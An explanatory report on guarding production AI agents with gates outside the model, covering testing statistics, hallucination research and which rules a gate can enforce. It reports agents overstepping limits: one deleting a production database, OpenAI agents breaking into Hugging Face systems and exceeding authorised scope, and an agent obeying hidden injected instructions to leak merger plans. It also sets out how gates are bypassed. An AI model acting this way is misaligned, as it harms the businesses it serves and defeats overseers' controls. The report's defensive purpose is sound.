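# Confidence and guarantees in production AI systems: can enforcement outside the model replace a reliable model?

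## The question and the terms it needs

A production AI system is software in everyday use that relies on an AI model for part of its work. The model here is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes in text and produces text. Companies use such systems to answer customers, search documents and write software, and also to take actions such as changing a booking, sending an email or paying a refund. Language models make mistakes in all of these tasks. They write false statements fluently and propose actions that nobody should carry out.

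A company can improve the model and measure how often it still fails. It can also build the rest of the system so that certain harms cannot happen whatever the model produces. How far the second approach can replace the first is partly a question about software and partly one that engineers in nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants have long faced, because they have to build safe systems from parts that fail.

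### How a production system works

A language model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program, often called the harness, assembles the model's input (instructions, the customer's message, relevant documents), sends it to the model and reads the output. The harness also gives the model a set of tools, which are functions the model can request by writing a name and arguments, such as looking up a particular order or refunding a given amount. A model connected to tools in this way is an agent. The tools depend on the infrastructure, meaning the accounts and permissions they run under, the network, the databases and the payment provider.

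Suppose a customer asks for a refund. The program passes the message to the model, the model outputs a request to look up the order, and the program runs the lookup and feeds the result back in. After a few such rounds, the model outputs a request to issue the refund. No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text, which other software has to turn into a payment.

Most external protection sits in the gap between the model's proposed action and its execution. *LedgerAgent* (2026), a design for agents that must follow company rules, includes a worked case in which a customer paid with a gift card and wants the refund on a Mastercard, and the model proposes that refund. Code outside the model checks the proposal against the order's payment history, blocks the call and returns the reason to the model. The model then explains the rule to the customer and resubmits the refund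 to the gift card. A check in this position is a gate, and the written rules it applies are the policy.

A company can change one of these parts without changing the others. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) contains sample records of agent runs that list the harness, the agent, the exact version of the language model and the policy file as separate entries, with a digital fingerprint for the policy file. Anyone reading such records can therefore see when a new model version runs under an old policy file.

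### The refund agent

This report uses one invented example throughout. An online shop runs a customer-service agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a day, and in 1 request out of 200 the agent proposes a refund that the shop's policy forbids. That is 50 forbidden refunds a day, or about 18,000 a year. If the shop paid them all, its finance department would worry, even though a 99.5% compliance rate sounds respectable for a component.

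This report relies on the distinction between confidence and guarantees. A claim of confidence is a statistical statement, drawn from tests or use, about how often a model or system fails. One such claim about this agent is "In testing, the agent proposed a forbidden refund in about 1 request out of 200." The claim is reliable only to the extent that the test requests resemble the real ones, and it no longer applies once the shop changes the model.

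The second sentence is a guarantee: "No refund above the limit reaches the payment provider, whatever the model produces, provided that every payment passes through the gate and the limit on file is correct." It covers every output the model could produce, including those no tester thought of, and still holds if the model is replaced. It depends, however, on the assumptions after "provided that". The components that must work correctly for those assumptions to hold form the trusted base. Here they are the gate, the record of the limit and the permissions that prevent payments by another route. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for rented models, uses the similar term "trust anchor" and sorts defences by it, because what a guarantee depends on determines which attackers it can withstand.

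Guarantees are also narrow. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) gives action control a strong rating, but only for limiting what an agent can reach, and only on the assumption that every action passes through the control point. The rating expressly does not cover abuse within that limit. For example, an agent held to a refund limit can still issue many wrong refunds below it.

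A guarantee can mainly cover safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens" whose violation someone can recognise at a definite moment. "No refund above the limit" is a safety property, but "customers receive fair treatment" is not, because there is no moment at which a program could detect the breach. Enforcement is the code or infrastructure outside the model that makes a violation impossible or stops it. Writing the limit into the model's instructions is not enforcement, because the model may still produce a violating request. *τ²-Bench*, a customer-service benchmark, has hundreds of lines of rules for each business domain, which *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as rules "that prompts alone enforce unreliably".

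A model may also write that it is 95% sure. This is stated confidence, which is model output like any other. Only testing can show whether it corresponds to the model's actual error rate.

### Hallucination and the two harms it causes

A hallucination is model output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. This includes invented identifiers and arguments in tool calls, such as a made-up order number. A model produces true and false sentences by the same process, which is part of why hallucination persists. It can happen without an attacker, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies fabrication as a normal failure of these systems.

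The harm can come through an action or through a statement that someone relies on. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how to grade agents, gives its refund agent eight rules, two of which closely match this division. One requires the agent to pass its tools only arguments that come from the task or from earlier look-ups. Another requires the final reply to assert only what those look-ups support. An agent can break either rule while following the other.

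The second kind of harm is easy to underrate because nothing visibly happens. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after travel. He bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

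Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The case is still useful because the loss came from the chatbot's statement, even though Air Canada's control over refunds worked. Staff declined a payment that the rules did not allow, and a perfect check on the payment system would not have changed the outcome. The tribunal also treated the company as equally responsible for a static page and a chatbot.

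### What can go wrong at the refund desk

For the invented shop, five failures cover most of the ground.

- The agent proposes an amount over the limit.
- It proposes a refund on another customer's order. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* includes a task of this type, with two look-alike customer accounts, and *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test environment for business agents, counts damage to other customers' records among the things an agent's action can cause.
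- It proposes a refund on an order number that does not exist.
- It proposes a refund that the policy permits but that was not due. The customer says the parcel never came, the amount is small, the order is real, and the parcel did come.
- It gives false advice about the refund rules, or promises something that will not happen.

The 1 in 200 figure counts only the first three, the refunds that the policy forbids. The other two add to that rate, and the shop may not know how often they happen.

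They also differ in what it takes to notice them. For the first three, the shop's own databases already hold the relevant facts: the limit, the owner of each order and the list of orders. In a typical case from *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules* (2026), a refund of 60 dollars against a refundable balance of 80 is allowed if the checks on ownership, permission, currency and open disputes all pass. The right response is to ask for more information if the permission is unknown, refuse if the customer definitely lacks it, and send the case to a person if there is a confirmed dispute freeze. All of these checks rely on records, and none of them can establish whether the parcel arrived.

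False advice is harder still to check, because the check has to judge what a sentence means. The refund tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) include a customer who demands far more than the agent may offer. A wrong reply promises the money or claims that the agent has passed the request to the finance department. In such cases a company may fall back on a judge, usually another model, that scores an action or an answer as acceptable or not. Like any fallible check, a judge can make two kinds of error. A miss lets a forbidden action through, and a false block stops a permitted one.

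### Where defence in depth comes from

Defence in depth means using several protections so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The phrase is a military one and, according to *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the French and German armies of the First World War used it for a deep system of trenches and strong points behind the front line. Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, later used "lines of defense" to describe trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. The term "defence in depth" itself seems to have entered nuclear work at Hanford in 1958, and a letter to Congress introduced it to civilian reactor safety in 1965.

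The NRC's longer history of the idea illustrates the reasoning with ships. A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one engine, however much effort goes into that one. Total failure is less likely still if the four engines are of different types. The commission's definition calls for layers such that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

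Aviation has a similar rule. In a 1988 circular, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, told designers to assume that any single element could fail during a flight "regardless of its probability", and said that such a failure should not prevent a safe landing. Its replacement, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still refers to a "no-single-failure requirement". Chemical engineers have layer of protection analysis, which the AIChE, their American professional body, traces to company methods published in a 2001 book.

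Fields that use layered protection instead of relying on one excellent component tend to share three features, according to Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*: failure is very harmful, the system is too complex to foresee every way it might fail, and nobody can list in advance everything that might happen to it. They cite the bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. Of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, which left a single low-voltage switch. The accident supports having a fourth layer, but it also shows that one event can disable several layers together, which is called a common-cause failure.

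A separate safety layer can also make safety easier to prove. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, give the examples of reactor trip systems and railway signals, which go to "stop" when equipment detects a fault. "Stop" is a safe state, a condition that the system can enter at any time and in which the harm in question cannot occur. Such layers are simple enough for engineers to examine thoroughly, so the proof of safety no longer has to rely on the complicated machinery next to them. An error by an AI controller then triggers the safety layer and interrupts service. This makes the error a reliability problem rather than a safety problem, and reliability usually requires much less rigorous evidence.

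This history does not justify using poor components, though. When an American study group endorsed defence in depth in 1969, it wanted the greatest emphasis on the first line of defence, a plant that runs reliably. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) also makes prevention the first priority and adds that having several layers does not justify running a plant with one of them missing. Nuclear engineers put layers around components that they had already made as good as they could. A company that puts a gate around a model it knows to be wrong 50 times a day is instead using the gate to make up for a poor component.

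### The question in two parts

The first part of the question is whether a company can bound the harm without a reliable model. In one sense it can, because an agent with no access to payments will never pay a wrong refund, and a gate that refuses every action will never let a harmful one through. So the second part is whether the system can also be useful without a reliable model.

The refund agent shows that a gate can prevent forbidden payments without ensuring that customers' requests are resolved. A perfect gate blocks 50 proposals a day, few enough for the shop's staff to review. If the model proposed a forbidden refund in half of all requests, the gate would still block every forbidden payment, but 5,000 customers a day would be waiting for someone to resolve their case. A gate can also block good output. Winther and Fredriksen observe that a monitor on an AI's output discards whatever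 it does not recognise as acceptable, including output better than a conventional method would have produced.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes two answers, using Winther and Fredriksen's names for them. In "safe use of AI", engineers treat the model as an untrusted part and focus on securing its use through permissions, gates, monitors and fallbacks. In "safe AI", they secure the model itself through training and tuning, so the evidence for safety is evidence about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for the first. Winther and Fredriksen lean the same way, but they write about machines that control physical processes and set aside human interaction with the AI, so their argument does not cover a customer who acts on bad advice.

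The choice depends partly on who can act. *From Models to Services* reviews 50 security defences. A company that rents its model can deploy 20 of them by itself, all on top of the unmodified service, but it needs the model's provider for the other 30.

Some researchers reject the choice between outside enforcement and a reliable model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes protections as complementary layers and "not as substitutes that designers can choose between", because each covers a different kind of failure. That may well be right for the safety of an agent as a whole. But a shop that wants to know whether a refund above the limit can ever leave its account is asking about a single harm, and outside enforcement might be able to replace a reliable model in preventing it.

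## How much confidence testing can give in a model

The shop can learn about its agent most directly by testing it. Staff collect refund requests, run them through the agent and count how often it proposes something the policy forbids. Suppose a new version handles 600 requests without a forbidden proposal. That is a good result, but it is weaker evidence that the agent is reliable than most people would guess.

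### What a clean test run rules out

Let p be the agent's true failure rate, meaning the share of requests on which it proposes a forbidden refund. If the test requests are independent of one another and resemble the real ones, the agent passes each test with probability 1 − p and passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest rate that survives is the solution of

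(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model passes n tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

If the agent passes all 600 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.5%. At 10,000 requests a day, this still allows 50 forbidden proposals a day, the same rate as the unreliable agent the shop started with. An agent with that failure rate would pass all 600 tests about one time in twenty. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.8%.

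| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | What that rate means for the shop | Shop traffic needed for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 50 forbidden proposals a day | under 1.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 a day | about 7 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 every 100 days | 300 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every 270 years or so | about 820 years |

Testing is much better at showing that an agent is unreliable than at showing that it is reliable. An agent that fails on 5% of requests has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 60 tests.

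### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) set out the classical argument that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) restates it with aviation's numbers. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the combined working lives of all aircraft of a given type. A modern type makes 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which is the basis for the figure of one failure in a billion flight hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

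They also give a rule of thumb that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of another n hours without one are about even. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible beforehand. The chance of n clean trials is then 1/(n + 1) and the chance of 2n clean trials is 1/(2n + 1), so after n clean trials, the chance that the next n are also clean is just over half. On this reasoning, the shop's 600 clean tests give about even odds of getting through the next 600 customers without a forbidden proposal.

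Aircraft still get certified because engineers have evidence besides testing. They examine the software's design and construction until they have good reason to think it contains no faults. If they are 95% confident of that, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours of testing without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more. The first year of service might need confidence over 100,000 hours, which takes only 10,000 hours of testing, and experience from that year then supports the prediction for the next. The method depends on understanding how the software works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine-learned systems because their behaviour comes from training on examples and their inner workings are opaque. Testers of a language model therefore can't use the tenfold multiplier.

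Even conventional software gets modest reliability targets when it is complicated. The main protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has about 100,000 lines of code. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of errors, so the software was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A reactor's protection system faces a demand only when something has gone wrong in the plant, but the refund agent faces 10,000 a day, so the same standard would allow it up to ten forbidden proposals a day.

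### Errors over many steps

Testing single steps understates how often an agent will fail at long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.99% of steps right.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and final, but real agents can do better or worse than it predicts. An agent may detect a failed look-up and retry. It may also retrieve the wrong order number at the second step and then carry out every later step correctly on the wrong order.

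The length of task that a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate, but at only 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%. The first figure is a lower limit because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

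The drop from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is steeper than a constant error rate would predict. If the model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or a little over 5 hours. The tasks probably differ in more than length, and the model probably fails at some kinds of work however short the task is. A company that lets an agent make payments will want a success rate far above 80%. Extrapolating from the 80% horizon with a constant error rate gives a 99% horizon of about 8 minutes. METR did not measure this, and the constant-rate assumption already fits badly, but the estimate gives some idea of how large the gap can be between a model's ability to do a job and its ability to do it every time.

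The shop also has to measure forbidden proposals separately from unfinished requests, because a model may give up on a task harmlessly or complete it by means that nobody authorised.

### Why a test result may not carry over

Everything so far assumes that the tests resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is demanding even for a modest target of one in 1,000. The testers must know accurately what real requests look like, sample them properly, and judge every test correctly. They must also assume that the future will be like the past. The shop might collect its 600 requests in March and face a very different mix in January, when many customers return Christmas presents that someone else paid for.

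The model can change too. In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, an article about running machine-learning systems, Murphy and Underwood warn that a model may not be the same system two hours later, even if its name hasn't changed. The provider may have installed a newly trained model, altered the hidden instructions or added safety controls, and most customers could not easily detect any of this. A clean record from before such a change is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave afterwards.

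The shop can rerun its tests, but stored answers become less useful as models change. Murphy and Underwood give the example of a test that asks "How many legs do humans have?" and expects "Two". A more careful model may reply that most people have two but some have one or none, and an automatic comparison will flag this as a deviation. Another common method is to send a new version a small share of real traffic and monitor its behavior. At 1% of traffic, the shop would need six days to see 600 requests. In a 2024 survey that Murphy and Underwood cite, half of the practitioners said they did not monitor their model's performance in production.

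Adversaries cause a more basic problem, because an average failure rate describes customers who aren't trying to exploit the agent's weaknesses. If one phrasing in 100,000 gets the agent to propose a forbidden refund, a random sample of 600 requests will miss it more than 99% of the time. But a customer who finds that phrasing can use it every day and post it online, and then the old average no longer applies to the requests the shop receives.

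A test with no observed failures can support only a narrow conclusion about a model's reliability, as OpenAI's recent models illustrate. During a test in July 2026, some of the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. How much the 0% result rules out depends on the number of runs, since 100 runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states in its change log that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

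In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Tests are good at catching failures like this one, which are common enough to appear in a limited number of runs. But the earlier good result for GPT-6 Astra gave no assurance about the next version.

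### Why models hallucinate

Whether better models could make these problems small enough to ignore depends partly on why models invent things. The best-known recent account is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical analysis by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. It explains hallucination partly by how models learn and partly by how developers score them.

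The first part concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Kalai and colleagues show that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier, because one can look up the probability it assigns to a statement and accept the statement if that probability exceeds a threshold. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors. The bound is

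error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text at that threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. According to the analysis, the error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The share of facts seen once matters because it is a standard estimate of how much a sample has missed altogether. The error-rate estimate extends an earlier one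 from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, which did not allow for a model that answers "I don't know".

The second part of the argument explains why such errors persist even though developers train models further after this stage, partly to reduce them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, includes an experiment on this. The researchers had a model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With GPT-5, this reduced the share of correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the change, even though it raised the model's average score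 from 0.05 to 0.28 when a wrong answer lost a point.

Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the expected score from an answer with probability p of being right is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 75%. The four leading models in their test abstained more often as the penalty rose, but they still answered too often. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

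*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment. The difference matters because better incentives can teach a model to abstain but cannot supply a fact it never learned.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the remedy on 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. These models were much smaller than the ones Kalai and colleagues used, so Moon's result does not refute theirs, but it does show that frequent abstention is poor evidence that a model judges well when to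 abstain.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a language model continues patterns in text and has no internal way to recognise when that text is no longer factual, so only an outside check can eliminate hallucination. They support this with results from their own checking system, which compares claims with a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. Their claim that a model cannot use uncertainty to decide when to abstain goes too far, because *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Their checking system also needs a store that already contains the relevant facts, and the shop has one for order numbers but not for whether a parcel arrived.

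*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. The proof does not establish how often hallucinations must occur, which is what a company needs to know.

The dispute over causes matters less for the refund desk than it might seem, because even a model that followed the proposed rule perfectly, answering only when it was more than 90% likely to be right, could still get nearly one answer in ten wrong.

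### Measured rates in 2026

The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, runs a factual recall test called AA-Omniscience. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention scores zero. In the company's 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a net score of 43. The difference between these figures suggests that it answered roughly 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%, so when it did not have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. GPT-6 Astra had the best net score, 44.

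Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. The lowest rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that knows very little can still get a low rate by declining to answer almost everything it does not know, so the rate is no guide to whether the model would be useful at a refund desk.

Other tests give lower error rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of questions wrongly on a deliberately hard test in 12 languages. The somewhat older GPT-5.2 was tested on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that about 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Small error rates compound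 here as well, because one response can contain many claims.

None of these figures is an estimate for the refund agent, because it works mostly from records it has just looked up, not from memory. They do show that a single published "hallucination rate" is nearly meaningless without a description of the test. A model's stated confidence cannot replace a test either.

### Where a falling error rate is enough

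A shop might argue that it doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a million, because a wrong refund does less harm than an aircraft failure and models are improving. This is a good argument when each error costs little. If the average forbidden refund costs the shop 40 dollars, fifty a day cost about 730,000 dollars a year, and a model that made a tenth as many errors would cut this to 73,000. The shop could establish that lower rate with about 6,000 tests with no failures, less than a day's traffic. It might then reasonably decide that the remaining errors cost less than building and staffing more controls.

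Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone adequate for everyday risks, and they accept a strategy of recovering from failures where some failures are tolerable. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they warn against applying everyday methods to critical systems, which need orders of magnitude more confidence.

The shop's calculation holds only if mistaken refunds still average about 40 dollars. One mistaken refund of 70,000 dollars would cost about as much as a whole year of the small ones, and a few thousand tests could easily miss an error that rare. A customer who learned how to trigger forbidden refunds would also make them far more frequent than they were in testing. A firm limit on each refund, and another on the total paid out in a day, would bound the losses enough for the average to be useful. Testing the model cannot provide those limits, so the shop has to enforce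 them outside it.

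## Gates that check each action before it runs

### One refund through a gate

The shop can enforce such a limit at the gate. Suppose a customer paid 120 dollars for a coat, later got 50 dollars back because of a torn lining, and now wants to return the coat for a full refund. The model outputs a request to call the refund tool for 120 dollars. The request then goes through five steps.

1. The harness intercepts the request before the refund tool runs. The request has fixed fields (an order number, an amount and a payment method), and the gate rejects it if a field is missing or holds the wrong kind of value.
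2. The gate looks up the order in the shop's own database: who placed it, what it cost, how the customer paid and how much the shop has already refunded. It takes the order number from the model's request but ignores anything else the model has written about the order.
3. The gate applies the rule. Earlier refunds plus the new one must not exceed the price, and 50 + 120 is more than 120.
4. The gate blocks the request, so the payment provider never receives it.
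5. The gate returns the reason to the model: only 70 dollars of this order remain refundable. The model can explain this to the customer and propose 70 dollars, and the new request goes through the same steps.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate of this kind and defined its decision exactly. Their rules come in three types. A permit marks a class of actions as allowed, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules an action out. The gate allows an action if and only if

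(at least one permit holds) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no applicable forbid holds) and (no check ended in an error).

An action that no permit covers therefore fails by default, and a generous permit cannot override an unmet requirement.

The design also makes a customer's confirmation valid only once and only for the exact action the customer saw, so the model cannot reuse a "yes" from earlier in the conversation. The gate records an approved action before the tool runs. If the connection drops during a payment and the request is repeated, that record prevents the shop from paying twice.

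The checks add very little delay. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, which describes a gate called FORGE, reports a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision on the server with 32 agents running at once.

### The same rule in the prompt

The shop could instead instruct the model never to refund more than a customer paid. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the company is only asking. In one of Baracaldo's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing. Access controls on the database could have stopped it. Baracaldo attributes the method's popularity to how easy it is to put any rule, however vague, in a prompt. A program can check a refund limit because the limit is exact, but for a vague rule, such as one against flattering the user, there may be nothing firmer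 than a prompt.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used the airline part of τ²-Bench to measure how well an agent follows a policy given in its prompt. The agent, an open model with 26 billion parameters, made 353 calls that would change a record, and 66.3% of them broke the policy. The figure falls to 36.8% if the policy's confirmation clause is read as letting one confirmation from the customer cover a batch of changes.

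The FORGE researchers ran a more direct comparison. They asked an agent to summarise a document in which an attacker had hidden instructions to email secret merger plans to an outside address. The agent sent the plans in all five trials with a prompt that warned against leaks, and in none of the five with the gate. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, five trials without a leak rule out only failure rates above about 45%. The main reason to trust the gate is therefore its design, which blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, whatever led the model to write it.

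Keeping the rule in the prompt still makes sense, because a model that has been given the rule should propose fewer forbidden refunds, and each blocked refund delays the customer.

### What a guarantee depends on

A gate can support a guarantee only if it works correctly, the information it uses is true, every action passes through it, and the model cannot alter it.

Leaving a route unchecked is probably the easiest mistake to make. If the refund agent can also run programs, it may be able to contact the payment provider without using the refund tool. FORGE covers tool calls and the usual software for web requests, but an agent that opens a raw network connection bypasses it.

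An agent that can edit the file containing the refund limit can raise the limit and then issue a larger refund without violating it. FORGE's guarantee therefore excludes any policy that lets an agent change the policy or the process that enforces it.

A gate is correct only if its rules are right and its program applies them as written. Sankar and colleagues wrote their gate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that the program's decision always matches the formal meaning of the rules. This is strong evidence that the program is correct, but people still have to check that the rules express what the company wanted.

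A gate needs true inputs, so above all it must not rely on the model's output for facts. In Yu and colleagues' system, facts come only from tool results and the user's messages. Users can also write things that are false, so a rule about the purchase date should use the date in the database.

Facts can also go out of date between the check and the payment. Suppose the coat customer has two chat windows open and asks for the remaining 70 dollars in both. If both checks run before either payment, both pass and the shop pays 140 dollars. Sankar and colleagues attach a revision number to each snapshot of the database, which makes it possible to detect whether the record has changed since the check.

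### When the gate cannot reach a decision

Sometimes the gate crashes or the database does not respond. A gate fails open if the action then goes ahead, and fails closed if it doesn't. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), the gates for an airline agent fail open so that bugs in them do not stop legitimate work. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), the gates for an agent that works with medical records fail closed.

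Suppose the shop's gate has an error on 1 request in 1,000, or ten a day. Failing closed leaves those ten customers waiting. Failing open lets their requests through unchecked, and at the agent's usual rate of 1 forbidden proposal in 200, the shop would pay a forbidden refund about once every 20 days. This estimate assumes that errors in the gate are independent of errors in the model, but a strange request may well cause both. A customer who discovers which input crashes the gate can also send it every time. If the gate fails open, the shop can no longer guarantee that it won't pay a refund above the limit, because the limit isn't enforced when the gate has an error.

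Missing data can have the same effect without any crash. For example, a rule may block a refund if the order has an open dispute. If the dispute record fails to load and the program treats absent facts as false, the refund goes through. A rule that allows the refund only if the record shows no dispute would block it. Datalog, the language of FORGE's rules, treats absent facts as false, so a missing approval blocks an action that needs one, but a missing record of a warning sign lets an action through. The gate that Sankar and colleagues built treats "false" and "could not check" as different results and allows nothing when a relevant check has failed.

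### Which rules a gate can enforce

There are rules that no gate can enforce, however well it is built. The classic result is from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise it, a mechanism that works by monitoring a program's actions can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something never happens. Once an agent breaks such a rule, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

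In the preprint *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) adapts this theory to agents, whose actions are often irreversible and can contain any data. Ray requires a gate to be sound, meaning that no sequence of actions it allows breaks the policy, and transparent, meaning that it never blocks or changes an action of an agent that is complying with the policy. Without the transparency requirement, a gate that blocks everything would qualify.

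The theorem is that a gate can meet both demands exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can work out, from the actions so far and the facts available to it, whether the next action would break the policy. If both conditions hold, the gate can track the history and refuse any action that would break the policy. To see why the policy must be a safety property, suppose it isn't. Then some endless sequence of actions violates it, even though at every point the agent could still have gone on to comply. A transparent gate has to allow each action in that sequence, because a compliant agent could have produced the same history, so the gate never prevents the violation.

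Ray illustrates the theory with an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules.

- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. A program can check the list, but whether a text contains personal data is a question of meaning, so the gate has to rely on a fallible judge.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day. The gate needs a running total for each recipient and a clock that the agent cannot change.
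- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more. The gate only has to store whether the user has done so.

A gate can enforce the last two without help from a model. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because an unconfirmed payment doesn't show that the agent has broken the rule. The confirmation may still arrive. The gate has to decide before the payment is sent, so it risks either allowing a payment that is never confirmed or blocking one that the agent would have confirmed. Holding the payment until the confirmation arrives would solve the problem, but only for actions that can wait.

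A deadline would not be enough either. If the rule requires a confirmation within an hour, the violation is clear when the hour is up, but the gate has no action to block at that moment. The company has to replace the rule with a different one that a gate can enforce, such as "no payment without an earlier confirmation".

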